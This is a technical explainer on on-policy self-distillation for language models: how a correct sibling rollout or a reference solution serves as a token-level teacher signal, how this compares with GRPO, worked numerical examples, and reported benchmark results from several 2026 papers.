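# Correct sibling rollouts as a teacher signal, and the risks of self-referential supervision

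## Groups of sampled answers and a model that teaches itself

A large language model is a program that continues text. After its initial training on large amounts of text, developers often improve it by having it attempt problems and adjusting it based on the results. A family of methods from 2026 extends this. The model answers the same problem several times, one of the correct answers goes into the prompt of a second copy of the model, and that copy scores the other answers word by word. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, proposed this for problems whose answers a program can check. Within months, other researchers had dropped the checking program and treated the model's most frequent answer as correct.

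Using a model as its own teacher is attractive because a right-or-wrong verdict carries little information about a long answer, and a stronger model that could explain the mistakes is often unavailable, especially to developers trying to surpass existing models. The risk is that the model may also train itself to repeat its own errors.

### Tokens, rollouts and groups

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones. The Qwen3 models, which much of this research uses, have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review by Robert and Qader (2026). At each position in an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the answer so far. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the answer, and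 repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different answers.

A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model, including its reasoning. The rollouts for one prompt in one training step form a group, and rollouts in the same group are siblings. Groups commonly contain eight or sixteen rollouts, though *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64.

A checker outside the model, either a program or an answer key, then marks each rollout. For mathematics it may compare final answers, and for code it may run tests. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses a typical rule, in which a rollout earns a reward of 1 if it contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

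### Turning marks into a training signal

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the dominant way of using these marks. GRPO compares each rollout with its siblings. In the simplest version, a rollout's advantage is its own reward minus the group's mean reward. If three of a group's eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each wrong one has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. Training pushes up the probability of the tokens in the three correct rollouts and pushes down that of the tokens in the other five, in proportion to their advantages.

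Every token in a rollout gets the same number because the checker gives one mark for the whole answer. If a wrong rollout has a thousand tokens and a single slip in algebra, the sound steps before the slip receive −0.375, as does the slip itself. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. GRPO relies on averaging to address it. Over many groups, steps that tend to appear in correct answers become more likely, and steps that tend to appear in wrong ones become less likely.

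The signal also disappears whenever the group is unanimous. If all eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.5 and G = 8 this is under 1%, but at p = 0.05 it is about 66%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no signal. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra prompts and discards the unanimous groups. It also reports that all-correct groups become more common as training proceeds, so the problem grows as the model improves.

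The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With three correct out of eight, the standard deviation is √15/8, or 0.48, and the advantages become roughly +1.29 and −0.77. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the division because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly every rollout gets right or nearly every one gets wrong. Hübotter and colleagues also use the undivided form. Both versions compute the advantage by comparing one mark per rollout among siblings.

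Two measures of success recur in this literature. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and researchers usually estimate it by averaging over many samples. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. A model that solves a problem three times in eight has a pass@1 of 37.5% and a pass@8 of about 98%, since the chance that all eight samples are wrong is only about 2%. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, and training makes it always solve one and never the other, its average pass@1 stays at 50% but its pass@8 drops from over 99% to 50%. If training also brings a small improvement on other problems, pass@1 rises while pass@k falls. Robert and Qader therefore insist on pass@k when judging whether a method has narrowed the range of solutions a model can find.

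### Distillation and its two directions

Another model can provide a richer signal than the checker's mark if it evaluates each token. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a teacher model, usually a larger one. These probabilities show which token the teacher ranks highest, which alternatives it rates nearly as likely, and which it gives almost no probability.

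Early distillation methods trained the student on texts from the teacher or from a dataset. In use, the student must continue from its own text, including its mistakes, which it hasn't been trained to do. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite an older result from imitation learning that a small error rate ε on the expert's path can, in the worst case, lead to a total error that grows with the square of the task's length. On-policy distillation instead trains the student on rollouts it writes itself. The teacher generates no text and only computes how likely it finds the possible next tokens at each position in the student's text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested this with students of 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. The students' average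 gains were 1.7 to 2.1 times those from earlier distillation methods, depending on the task.

Training then needs a number for how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the vocabulary it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log[P(v)/Q(v)],

summed over every token v. It is zero when P and Q agree and it is not symmetric, so the order matters. Forward KL puts the teacher first and weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability. The student pays heavily for neglecting anything the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL puts the student first, and the student pays heavily for favouring anything the teacher considers unlikely.

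In a constructed example with a three-token vocabulary, the teacher rates two tokens as equally good next steps and the third as almost certainly wrong. One student concentrates its probability on one of the good tokens, and another spreads its probability evenly.

| | Teacher | Student that settles | Student that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "factor" | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| "substitute" | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
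| "guess" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Forward KL | | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The spreading student is much closer to the teacher when measured by forward KL, even though it guesses a third of the time. The settled student is closer by reverse KL, despite having almost lost one of two good methods. Agarwal and colleagues observed the same trade-off in summarisation, where moving from forward to reverse KL reduced the variety of the outputs and often raised their quality. Several of the self-teaching methods use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure that falls between forward and reverse KL and compares each distribution with a mixture of the two.

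### Privileged information

Ordinary distillation requires a better model as the teacher. The alternative is to use the same model as the teacher and give it privileged information, which is information the teacher has during training but the student will not have in use. Robert and Qader trace the idea to Vapnik and Vashist, who developed a theory of learning with such information in 2009. In that theory, the extra information only helps identify which training examples are difficult and never enters the final decision, so the learner benefits from it without having to copy it.

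On-policy self-distillation applies this to language models. The student receives the prompt and writes a rollout. The self-teacher, which is the same model or a frozen or slowly updated copy, receives the prompt and the privileged information and computes its next-token probabilities along the student's rollout. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the self-teacher's. The two start from the same weights, so any initial difference between them comes from the privileged information in the self-teacher's prompt. Song and Zheng list several kinds of privileged information that researchers have used, including reference solutions (worked solutions that come with a dataset), expert demonstrations, system instructions and feedback on the student's attempt.

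A correct sibling rollout could also serve as the teacher signal. This requires no expert or dataset of solutions, but the model must succeed at least once.

### Copying, counting or showing a correct rollout

Training a model on its own successes is older than self-distillation, and the most direct way is to have the model imitate them. *STaR* (2022) prompts a model to reason step by step, fine-tunes it on the solutions that reach the correct answer, and repeats the process. When the model gets a problem wrong, the method gives it the correct answer, asks for a justification, and adds that to the training text, which already uses a form of privileged information. *STaR* acknowledges that many poor justifications pass the filter when guessing often succeeds, as with yes-or-no questions. Rejection fine-tuning likewise samples solutions and trains the model on the correct ones. *DeepSeekMath*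 compared a version that samples once from the initial model with one that keeps sampling from the model as it changes. The two performed similarly early in training, but the second was clearly better later.

In the group of eight, copying would use the text of the three correct rollouts as training targets and discard the other five. GRPO trains on all eight, but a correct rollout affects its wrong siblings only by raising the group mean. A wrong rollout therefore gets −0.375 whether the three correct ones used elegant algebra or brute force.

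With the text of a correct rollout in its prompt, the self-teacher scores a failed sibling token by token. Two tokens in the same failed rollout can therefore receive different scores, since the self-teacher may rate one as likely and the other as very unlikely. The student is not trained to reproduce the successful text, as it would be with copying. Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. It replaces GRPO's one number per rollout with a separate number for each possible next token. The checker does not verify these numbers, so whether they identify real mistakes depends on the self-teacher.

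### What "no feedback" can mean

Papers and summaries often describe these methods as working without feedback, and the phrase covers quite different conditions.

Some environments return text, such as an error message that names the line where a program divided by zero and the input that caused the failure. This feedback is available even when every rollout in the group has failed. In the prompt template of Hübotter and colleagues, the self-teacher receives a correct sibling if the group contains one, and the error message otherwise.

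Other environments, including most mathematics and multiple-choice training, return only a pass-or-fail mark. Hübotter and colleagues call this condition "without rich feedback". The correct sibling matters most here because it is the only extra information the self-teacher gets. An outside checker still decides which sibling is correct, and if all eight rollouts fail, there is no correct sibling to show.

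Finally, there may be only a prompt and no outside mark of correctness. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, study this case. Both methods sample a group of rollouts, treat the most frequent final answer (the consensus answer) as correct, and show the self-teacher a rollout that reaches it. A result obtained with a checker is therefore no evidence that the same procedure works without one.

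### Degrees of self-reference

Li and colleagues argue that earlier self-distillation is "self" only in that teacher and student share parameters, since the information that makes the teacher better still comes from outside. The point is fair, and it suggests treating self-referential supervision as a matter of degree. In such supervision, the model supplies the training targets and, in the full case, also judges them to be correct. The content that the self-teacher sees can come from the model or from outside, and so can the decision that this content is right.

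A reference solution provides both the decision about what is correct and the content of the solution from outside the model. When a correct sibling and a checker replace it, only the decision comes from outside, and the model provides the content. The checker gives at most eight yes-or-no verdicts for a group of eight rollouts, while the self-teacher computes about 150 million probabilities for a single rollout of 1,024 tokens. Most of these probabilities are close to zero, but all of them come from the model, as does the solution they depend on.

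GATES, a 2026 method by Stein and colleagues, uses the reverse mixture. Gkountouras and colleagues discuss it as the closest method to their own. Its self-teacher reads an outside document, and agreement among the self-teacher's own answers determines whether training uses the signal. With a vote over siblings, both the content and the decision come from the model. People still supply the prompts and the program that extracts the final answers, but neither contains any information about which answer is right. When all eight rollouts are wrong, a checker leaves the self-teacher with no sibling to learn from, but a vote can still select one if enough of the wrong rollouts agree.

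## How a correct sibling answer becomes a token-by-token teacher

Hübotter and colleagues published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in January 2026. It is easiest to follow in its pass-or-fail form, where the environment returns no error messages and an outside checker picks the sibling answer.

### One training step

The pass-or-fail experiments used undergraduate science questions with four answer options, and tasks in which the model had to write a correct call to a software tool. Each training step sampled eight rollouts for each of 32 questions, and the checker marked every rollout.

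For each rollout, the program then assembles a prompt for the self-teacher. It contains, in this order:

- the original question
- the words "Correct solution:" and the text of a successful rollout
- the instruction "Correctly solve the original question."

The full template also has a paragraph for error messages, which is omitted when the environment returns none. Some details appear only in the instructions for the released code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation (SDPO)* (2026). By default, a rollout needs a reward of at least 1 to count as a success. If the model marks off its preliminary thinking from its answer, the code also removes that thinking from the successful rollout, so the self-teacher receives only the written-out solution.

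The rollout to be scored goes after this prompt, where the model's answer would normally appear. Because the rollout's text already exists, the self-teacher can compute probabilities for all positions in parallel, rather than one token at a time as in sampling.

Hübotter and colleagues found that the extra pass added only a small amount of time per step over GRPO, though they note that the increase is proportionally larger for small models with short answers. Robert and Qader, however, cite a comparison at equal budgets in which a step took 20.6 seconds with a closely related method and 11.2 seconds with GRPO.

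Finally, training moves the student's probabilities toward the self-teacher's along every rollout that has a teacher prompt. The checker's mark affects this calculation only by determining which text goes into the self-teacher's prompt. A token in a failed rollout can therefore receive a positive score, and a token in a correct rollout can receive a negative one.

### The loss, the gradient and the advantage

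Let x be the question, f the text of the successful sibling, and y the rollout to be scored. At position t, the student gives each token v the probability S(v) = π(v | x, y before t), where π is the model. The self-teacher gives it T(v) = π(v | x, f, y before t). The only difference is f. The loss is the reverse KL divergence, added up over the positions in the rollout:

L = Σₜ KL(S‖T) = Σₜ Σᵥ S(v) · log[S(v)/T(v)].

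Training treats T as a constant. Without this restriction, training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the sibling answer and match the student.

The gradient tells the optimiser how to change the model's weights. Differentiating S(v) · log[S(v)/T(v)] gives two terms. One of them sums to zero over the vocabulary, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The other gives

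∇L = E[ Σₜ Σᵥ S(v) · log[S(v)/T(v)] · ∇log S(v) ],

where E is the average over rollouts that the student samples. The factor ∇log S(v) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make token v more likely. Since training moves against the gradient, the sign flips, and each token is pushed up or down according to log[T(v)/S(v)]. This has the same form as the update in GRPO, with a different advantage:

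- GRPO: A = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G), the same for every token in rollout i
- SDPO: A(v) = log[T(v)/S(v)], a separate number for every possible token at every position

An existing GRPO program therefore needs few changes to run SDPO.

The gradient treats the text before each position as fixed. It does not account for how choosing one token changes what the student will write later, and so how far the student will be from the self-teacher at later positions. Hübotter and colleagues also tried adding a term for this effect, but found no measurable gain that would justify the added complexity.

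### One token, worked through

Suppose the question is to solve 2x + 6 = 10. A successful sibling subtracts 6 from both sides and finds x = 2. A failed rollout adds 6 to the right-hand side instead and ends with x = 8. Just before the mistake, the student assigns next-token probabilities of 0.6 to "add", 0.3 to "subtract" and 0.1 to "divide". The self-teacher, which has the successful sibling in its prompt, assigns them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

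The SDPO advantages are log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 for "add", log(0.7/0.3) = +0.85 for "subtract" and log(0.1/0.1) = 0 for "divide". If three of the group's eight rollouts succeeded, GRPO gives every token in the failed rollout an advantage of −0.375.

These advantages change probabilities indirectly, through the logits, which are the raw scores the model computes for each token. The model converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the others. The table shows the direction and relative size of the push on each logit, before the learning rate and any averaging.

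| | "add" | "subtract" | "divide" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Self-teacher's probability | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| SDPO advantage | −1.10 | +0.85 | 0 |
| SDPO push | −0.42 | +0.38 | +0.04 |
| GRPO push if the rollout has "add" here | −0.15 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| GRPO push if the rollout has "subtract" here | +0.23 | −0.26 | +0.04 |

The update pushes "Divide" up slightly even though its advantage is zero, because each advantage is compared with the student's average at that position, which is 0.6 × (−1.10) + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.41. This average is the negative of the KL divergence, so it is never positive, whether or not the rollout is correct.

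The two GRPO rows differ because GRPO acts on the token the student drew. If a rollout correctly subtracts 6 and then fails because of an arithmetic error, GRPO makes "subtract" less likely at this position. The SDPO push is the same whichever token the student drew here, because it depends only on the two sets of probabilities.

In this example, the self-teacher's extra information is the sibling's solution. Dividing both sides by 2 is also a good way to start, but the sibling didn't do it, and the self-teacher gives "divide" no more probability here than the student does. If several siblings had succeeded, the scores could have depended on which one was shown.

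The self-teacher also has to score the text that follows from the mistake. Once the rollout contains "2x = 16", its own logic leads to 8, but the sibling's answer is 2, so the two support different continuations. The formula applies unchanged to these later tokens and does not mark where the first error occurred.

### Groups with no success, one success or only successes

If every rollout fails, the template contains only the question and the instruction to solve it correctly, so it gives the self-teacher no information about the answer. A second implementation, described in Hugging Face's *SDPO*, produces a mask along with the self-teacher's inputs, presumably to exclude such rollouts from the loss. It also warns the user when few or no rollouts get a teacher prompt.

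In a group of eight, one correct rollout is enough to serve as the teacher for the seven failures. On a problem the model solves 5% of the time, about 83% of the groups with any success have exactly one. All the failures in such a group get their scores from the same text, with no other correct solution to offset its peculiarities.

Descriptions of the method differ on what the self-teacher should see when the rollout being scored is already correct. The template of Hübotter and colleagues shows the self-teacher that rollout's own text as the correct solution, so it can predict nearly every next token by copying. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the self-teacher gives it 0.99, the advantage is log(0.99/0.3) = +1.19. If the student already gave it 0.99, the advantage is zero. The effect is close to imitating the successful rollout, with the strongest push on the tokens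 to which the student gave the lowest probability.

The released code has a different default. According to the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, it does not use a rollout's own successful text as the demonstration, so another correct sibling could still be used. The Hugging Face documentation lists a setting with the same name and default, but describes it as skipping the teacher prompt whenever the rollout is correct. Taken literally, this would mean that correct rollouts receive no teacher signal from their siblings.

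*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) gives a formula that draws a rollout at random from all the correct ones in the group, so in a group with three successes, a correct rollout would get its own text a third of the time. The paper's description of its experiments, however, specifies a correct rollout other than the one being scored. A rollout scored against itself gets support for its own approach, while one scored against a sibling may lose probability wherever the two solutions differ, even though both are right. Results from implementations that differ on this choice may therefore not be directly comparable.

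The same choice determines what happens when all eight rollouts succeed, as they will in 43% of groups on a problem that the model solves 90% of the time. GRPO then gives every rollout an advantage of zero. SDPO can still produce non-zero advantages, because a solution in the prompt changes the self-teacher's probabilities even when the rollout being scored is correct. Since the checker marked every rollout correct, these updates can only favour some correct solutions over others. They may still be useful, for example if they make answers clearer, but the marks provide no evidence of that.

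### A slower teacher, fewer tokens and a bounded loss

In the simplest version of SDPO, the self-teacher always has the student's current weights. It improves as the student does, but an error that the student picks up also passes straight into its teacher. Hübotter and colleagues found that training with such a teacher eventually broke down in their coding experiments. They therefore slow the teacher down with an exponential moving average. After each step, the teacher's weights θ′ move a small way toward the student's weights θ:

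θ′ ← (1 − α)θ′ + αθ.

The contribution of any earlier state halves in about 14 steps in the pass-or-fail runs, where α is 0.05, and in about 69 steps in the coding runs, where α is 0.01. From the first update onward, the student and the self-teacher differ in their weights as well as their prompts, and part of each advantage reflects this delay.

The alternative is to combine the current self-teacher's probabilities, T, with those of the initial self-teacher, T₀, which uses the initial weights and also has the sibling in its prompt. The combined probability of token v is proportional to T₀(v)^(1−α) · T(v)^α. This avoids storing a slowly changing set of weights, but needs another scoring pass through the initial model.

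Comparing the full vocabulary at every position would also take a great deal of memory. SDPO keeps only the K tokens that the student rates most likely and combines the rest into one category. With K = 100, as in the pass-or-fail runs, a rollout of 1,024 tokens has about 103,000 advantages instead of about 150 million. The approximation loses little if the student and self-teacher concentrate their probability on the same tokens. But a good next token outside the student's top 100 cannot get its own advantage, however highly the self-teacher rates it.

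The choice of divergence changes the advantages themselves. The logarithm of T/S belongs to reverse KL, which Hübotter and colleagues used in their coding runs. For the pass-or-fail runs they chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence, after a search that compared it with forward KL. The same differentiation then gives

A(v) = ½ · log[M(v)/S(v)],

where M(v) is the average of S(v) and T(v). In the equation example, the advantages shrink from −1.10, +0.85 and 0 to −0.20, +0.26 and 0. They also have a lower limit. If the student gives a token 0.6 and the self-teacher gives it one in ten thousand, the reverse-KL advantage is −8.7. With Jensen–Shannon it is about −0.35, and it cannot go any lower. This helps to explain why the choice makes training more stable, since a single token that the self-teacher considers nearly impossible can no longer dominate the update.

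By default, the Hugging Face implementation instead uses reverse KL on only the token that occurs in the rollout. At the mistake in the example, "add" would receive −1.10 and neither alternative would receive a number. The other tokens would still gain probability when "add" lost it, but in proportion to the probabilities the student already gave them. This signal is denser than GRPO's single number per rollout, but it discards the self-teacher's specific preference for "subtract". Two experiments that both report using SDPO can therefore differ considerably in what the student learns from each position.

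### Why accept a biased signal?

Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased with respect to expected reward, the average mark the student's rollouts would receive. GRPO computes its advantages directly from the marks, so over many groups its updates average out to a direction that raises expected reward. SDPO's advantages depend instead on how the self-teacher responds to a piece of text, so their average may not point in that direction.

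Suppose that "add" always leads to a wrong answer, while "subtract" and "divide" always lead to the right one. At this point the student has a 0.4 chance of success, so the true advantages are 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 for "add" and 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 for each of the other two. SDPO's values were −1.10 for "add", +0.85 for "subtract" and 0 for "divide". SDPO correctly discourages "add", but it favors "subtract" over "divide" even though they are equally good. Sampling more rollouts might not correct this, because the difference comes from the self-teacher's reaction to the sibling, not from chance in the marks.

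Accepting the bias lowers the variance. GRPO's uniform push is a noisy guide to what any single token contributed, whereas SDPO estimates each token's contribution directly. Hübotter and colleagues compare this to the familiar choice in reinforcement learning between waiting for the actual outcome and using a learned prediction of it. Predictions are biased, but they fluctuate less and often allow faster learning.

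The comparison is limited because SDPO has no separate step that measures the self-teacher's scores against the checker's marks. The usual methods of this kind keep adjusting the predictor to match the rewards the system actually receives, which gives them a way to correct its errors. In SDPO, the self-teacher changes only because its weights follow the student's. If it consistently overrates a poor step, the checker can affect this only indirectly, through the choice of future siblings.

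In an appendix, Hübotter and colleagues describe the same objective as reinforcement learning in which the reward for each token is the logarithm of the probability that the self-teacher gives it, plus a bonus for keeping the student's choices varied. On this reading, the student learns to produce text to which the self-teacher gives high probability. This raises the number of correct answers to the extent that such text is also correct.

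A mixture of both signals is also possible:

A = λ · A(GRPO) + (1 − λ) · A(SDPO).

With λ = 0.9, the setting Hübotter and colleagues tested, a sampled "add" in the failed rollout gets 0.9 × (−0.375) + 0.1 × (−1.10) = −0.45. A sampled "subtract" gets −0.25, so the mixture still discourages the better step if the rollout fails later, but less strongly. The mixture helped their smallest model on coding problems and slightly hurt larger ones. The researchers suggest that a weak model is a less reliable self-teacher and benefits more from the checker's raw marks.

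### Showing a reference solution instead

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), at about the same time in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. The name is also used for the wider family of methods, but their version uses a reference solution from the dataset. The self-teacher's prompt contains the problem and this solution, followed by a request to "solve this problem using your own approach". As in SDPO, the self-teacher then scores the student's rollout without writing an answer.

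OPSD already has the solution, so it needs neither a group of rollouts nor a checker to find one. The student writes a single rollout per problem, up to 1,024 tokens long, and learns from it whether or not it is correct. It can therefore learn even from problems it never solves, which is the main practical advantage over using a sibling. However, someone has to supply the solutions. Zhao and colleagues used up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions from a more powerful language model, so the student still learns from a larger model's work even though no larger model scores its tokens.

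A short rollout doesn't necessarily lose much of the signal. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. They suggest that the text already written makes later tokens increasingly predictable to the self-teacher, so its predictions differ less from the student's. An early mistake might therefore get a strong correction, while the steps that follow from it look natural.

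OPSD also keeps the self-teacher fixed at the model's initial weights and uses forward KL. Forward KL did better than the alternatives in a comparison on one small model. Robert and Qader derive that, under forward KL, the push on a token's logit is proportional to T(v) − S(v). In the equation example, this gives −0.4 for "add", +0.4 for "subtract" and zero for "divide".

Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words, such as the connecting phrases in a chain of reasoning, often produced larger divergences than numbers and mathematical terms. Without a limit, these words would have dominated training. OPSD therefore caps how much each vocabulary token can contribute to the loss at each position. Once a contribution exceeds the cap, small changes in the student's probability no longer affect it, so it adds nothing to the gradient. The cap applies to large differences of any kind, so it could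 also weaken the correction of a mathematical mistake if the self-teacher disagrees strongly enough.

The teacher and student can differ in more than the privileged information. Qwen3 models can answer directly or, in thinking mode, reason at length first. Zhao and colleagues got the best results with thinking mode off for the student and on for the self-teacher. Part of the signal may therefore come from the difference between the two modes, and that part would be present even without a reference solution.

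### Showing failures as well as successes

A sibling method can also use the rollouts that SDPO leaves out of the prompt. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each group of eight into correct and incorrect rollouts, always excluding the one about to be scored. By default, the self-teacher's prompt contains two successful siblings and one failed sibling, each labelled as a success or failure. The paper also tests a version with successes alone. The rest of the step works as in SDPO, with reverse KL as the loss for mathematics and Jensen–Shannon divergence for other tasks.

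In a group with three successes and five failures, each failed rollout can be paired with any two of the three successes and any one of the four other failures. That gives 12 possible combinations, compared with a choice of three siblings in SDPO. A correct rollout is paired with the two other successes and one of the five failures. The exclusion rule prevents a rollout from receiving its own text, which avoids the copying problem in SDPO's printed template. But if a group has only one success, that rollout can't be paired with a successful sibling.

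The second success is meant to show the self-teacher that there may be more than one way to reach the answer. In the equation example, a sibling that divides first could raise the probability of "divide" alongside "subtract". The failure is meant to show a plausible mistake, such as adding 6, so that the self-teacher can recognise it in another rollout. The checker has more influence here than in SDPO, because its negative marks also determine what goes into the prompt.

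Longer prompts take more time to process, and Yu and colleagues report that each step took 9.1% longer than with SDPO on coding problems and 33.3% longer on chemistry questions. Adding a failure to two successes improved results on both, but a failure alone gave worse results than a success.

Failed text in the prompt can also have the opposite effect. On coding problems, Hübotter and colleagues added the student's own failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt, together with a correct sibling and the error message. When this self-teacher wrote new programs, 30% produced the same result as the failed attempt, compared with 10% when the attempt was absent. The trained student also became less varied in its choices and less accurate. Hübotter and colleagues showed the self-teacher the same text it then had to score, which makes copying easy, while Yu and colleagues show it a different failed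 attempt. That difference could still shrink if the failed sibling makes the same mistake in nearly the same words.

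## Results when an outside checker picks the sibling

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO in the pass-or-fail setting, giving each run five hours on four GPUs. They started from two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct. The tasks were tool calls and multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science. Equal training time is a fairer test than equal steps because it accounts for SDPO's extra scoring pass and any extra length in GRPO's answers.

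The scores below estimate pass@1, in percent, from 16 answers to each held-out question. Each is the best score the run reached in the five hours.

| | Qwen3-8B, untrained | GRPO | SDPO | Olmo3-7B, untrained | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 | 22.8 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 37.7 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 30.8 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 16.2 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
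| Materials | 58.9 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 36.7 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 57.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 39.3 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Hübotter and colleagues report overall results of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO, although the ten pairs in the table average 70.0% and 66.8%. SDPO scores higher in seven of the ten pairs and lower on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo.

Most of SDPO's average lead comes from Olmo on chemistry. Without that result, the lead drops from 3.3 points to 1.0. The size of the Olmo chemistry win also depends on tuning, since each method used a single configuration for every task and model. When Hübotter and colleagues picked the best configuration for each combination separately, GRPO rose from 56.7% to 67.7% on Olmo chemistry, while SDPO stayed at 80.0%. SDPO's lead there is still large, but it shrinks from 23.3 points to 12.3.

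SDPO's advantage over GRPO was greatest early on. After one hour, SDPO averaged 64.1% and GRPO 56.2%. In biology, SDPO then led by more than 12 points on both models, but four hours later it was about 3 points behind.

SDPO also shortened the answers, to an average of 256 tokens on Qwen3-8B and 344 on Olmo. A version of GRPO that also makes one update per batch averaged 821 and 1,095. In one chemistry example, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Shorter answers take less compute to generate, but some of the missing text is hesitation and rechecking, which may be useful on harder problems.

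### The sibling's share of the coding gains

Coding environments return error messages as well as a mark, so Hübotter and colleagues could measure what each source of information contributed. They trained and evaluated on the same 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. They used half of each problem's tests to determine the mark during training and the full set to calculate the reported score.

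After 60 training steps, Qwen3-8B reached 39.9% when the self-teacher received only error messages, 42.6% with only correct siblings, and 48.3% with both. GRPO reached 41.2% within 80 steps. The sibling alone therefore beat GRPO by only 1.4 points, which is comparable to the variation between runs. Most of SDPO's advantage on coding depended on having error messages too.

The self-teacher's own ability to write programs did not predict this result. Before training, it solved 42.4% of problems with only the sibling in its prompt and 42.5% with both kinds of information. Yet its scores produced a much better student when it had both.

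The benefit also depended on the model. Among Qwen3 models, SDPO's lead over GRPO on coding was small at the smallest sizes and grew up to 8 billion parameters. Among the older Qwen2.5 models, SDPO did worse than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters and better at 7 billion. Hübotter and colleagues argue that larger models make better use of information in their prompts. These runs included error messages, so they don't show how the value of a sibling alone changes with size.

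### GRPO catches up in longer runs

*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the science and tool-use comparison to ten hours. It used the same questions and SDPO settings, with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the best scores so far, averaged over the five tasks, and includes the paper's own method, sample routing.

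| | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO | 64.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, sample routing | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 61.8 | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, SDPO | 65.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, sample routing | 65.8 | 71.2 | 74.2 |

The table understates SDPO's decline because it reports best-so-far scores, which cannot fall. No SDPO run set a new best after the fifth hour. On Qwen3-4B, the runs on biology, materials and tool use never beat their best score from the first hour. The training curves for Qwen3-8B show accuracy on chemistry and tool use falling well below its earlier peak.

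The two studies differ on which method was ahead on Qwen3-8B after five hours, mainly because of biology. GRPO scored 59.9% on biology in the original experiment and 68.1% in the new one, but the test has only 50 questions, so the difference is about four questions. With GRPO's original biology score, SDPO would still have been slightly ahead. The small biology test cannot explain the results on Qwen3-4B, where SDPO's best score after ten hours trailed GRPO's on all five tasks.

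Li, Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the collapse. One is that when a rollout is already correct, the self-teacher may favour one correct method over another depending on which sibling it is given, as in the equation example. The resulting updates can move the student between equally good solutions without removing any errors.

They tested this on chemistry by applying SDPO to only some of the rollouts. Training on failed rollouts alone kept most of the benefit, while training on correct ones alone lowered accuracy and made the run unstable. This is fairly direct evidence, at least for implementations that, like theirs, never use a rollout as its own demonstration.

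The other explanation is that the self-teacher's scores become less reliable. As the student learns, the sibling changes the self-teacher's predictions less, so there is less to learn from the difference. The entropy of those predictions, which measures how widely they spread probability across tokens, also rose during training. The rise in entropy is weaker evidence because the self-teacher's weights follow the student's, so a student that was deteriorating for some other reason would also make its teacher less certain.

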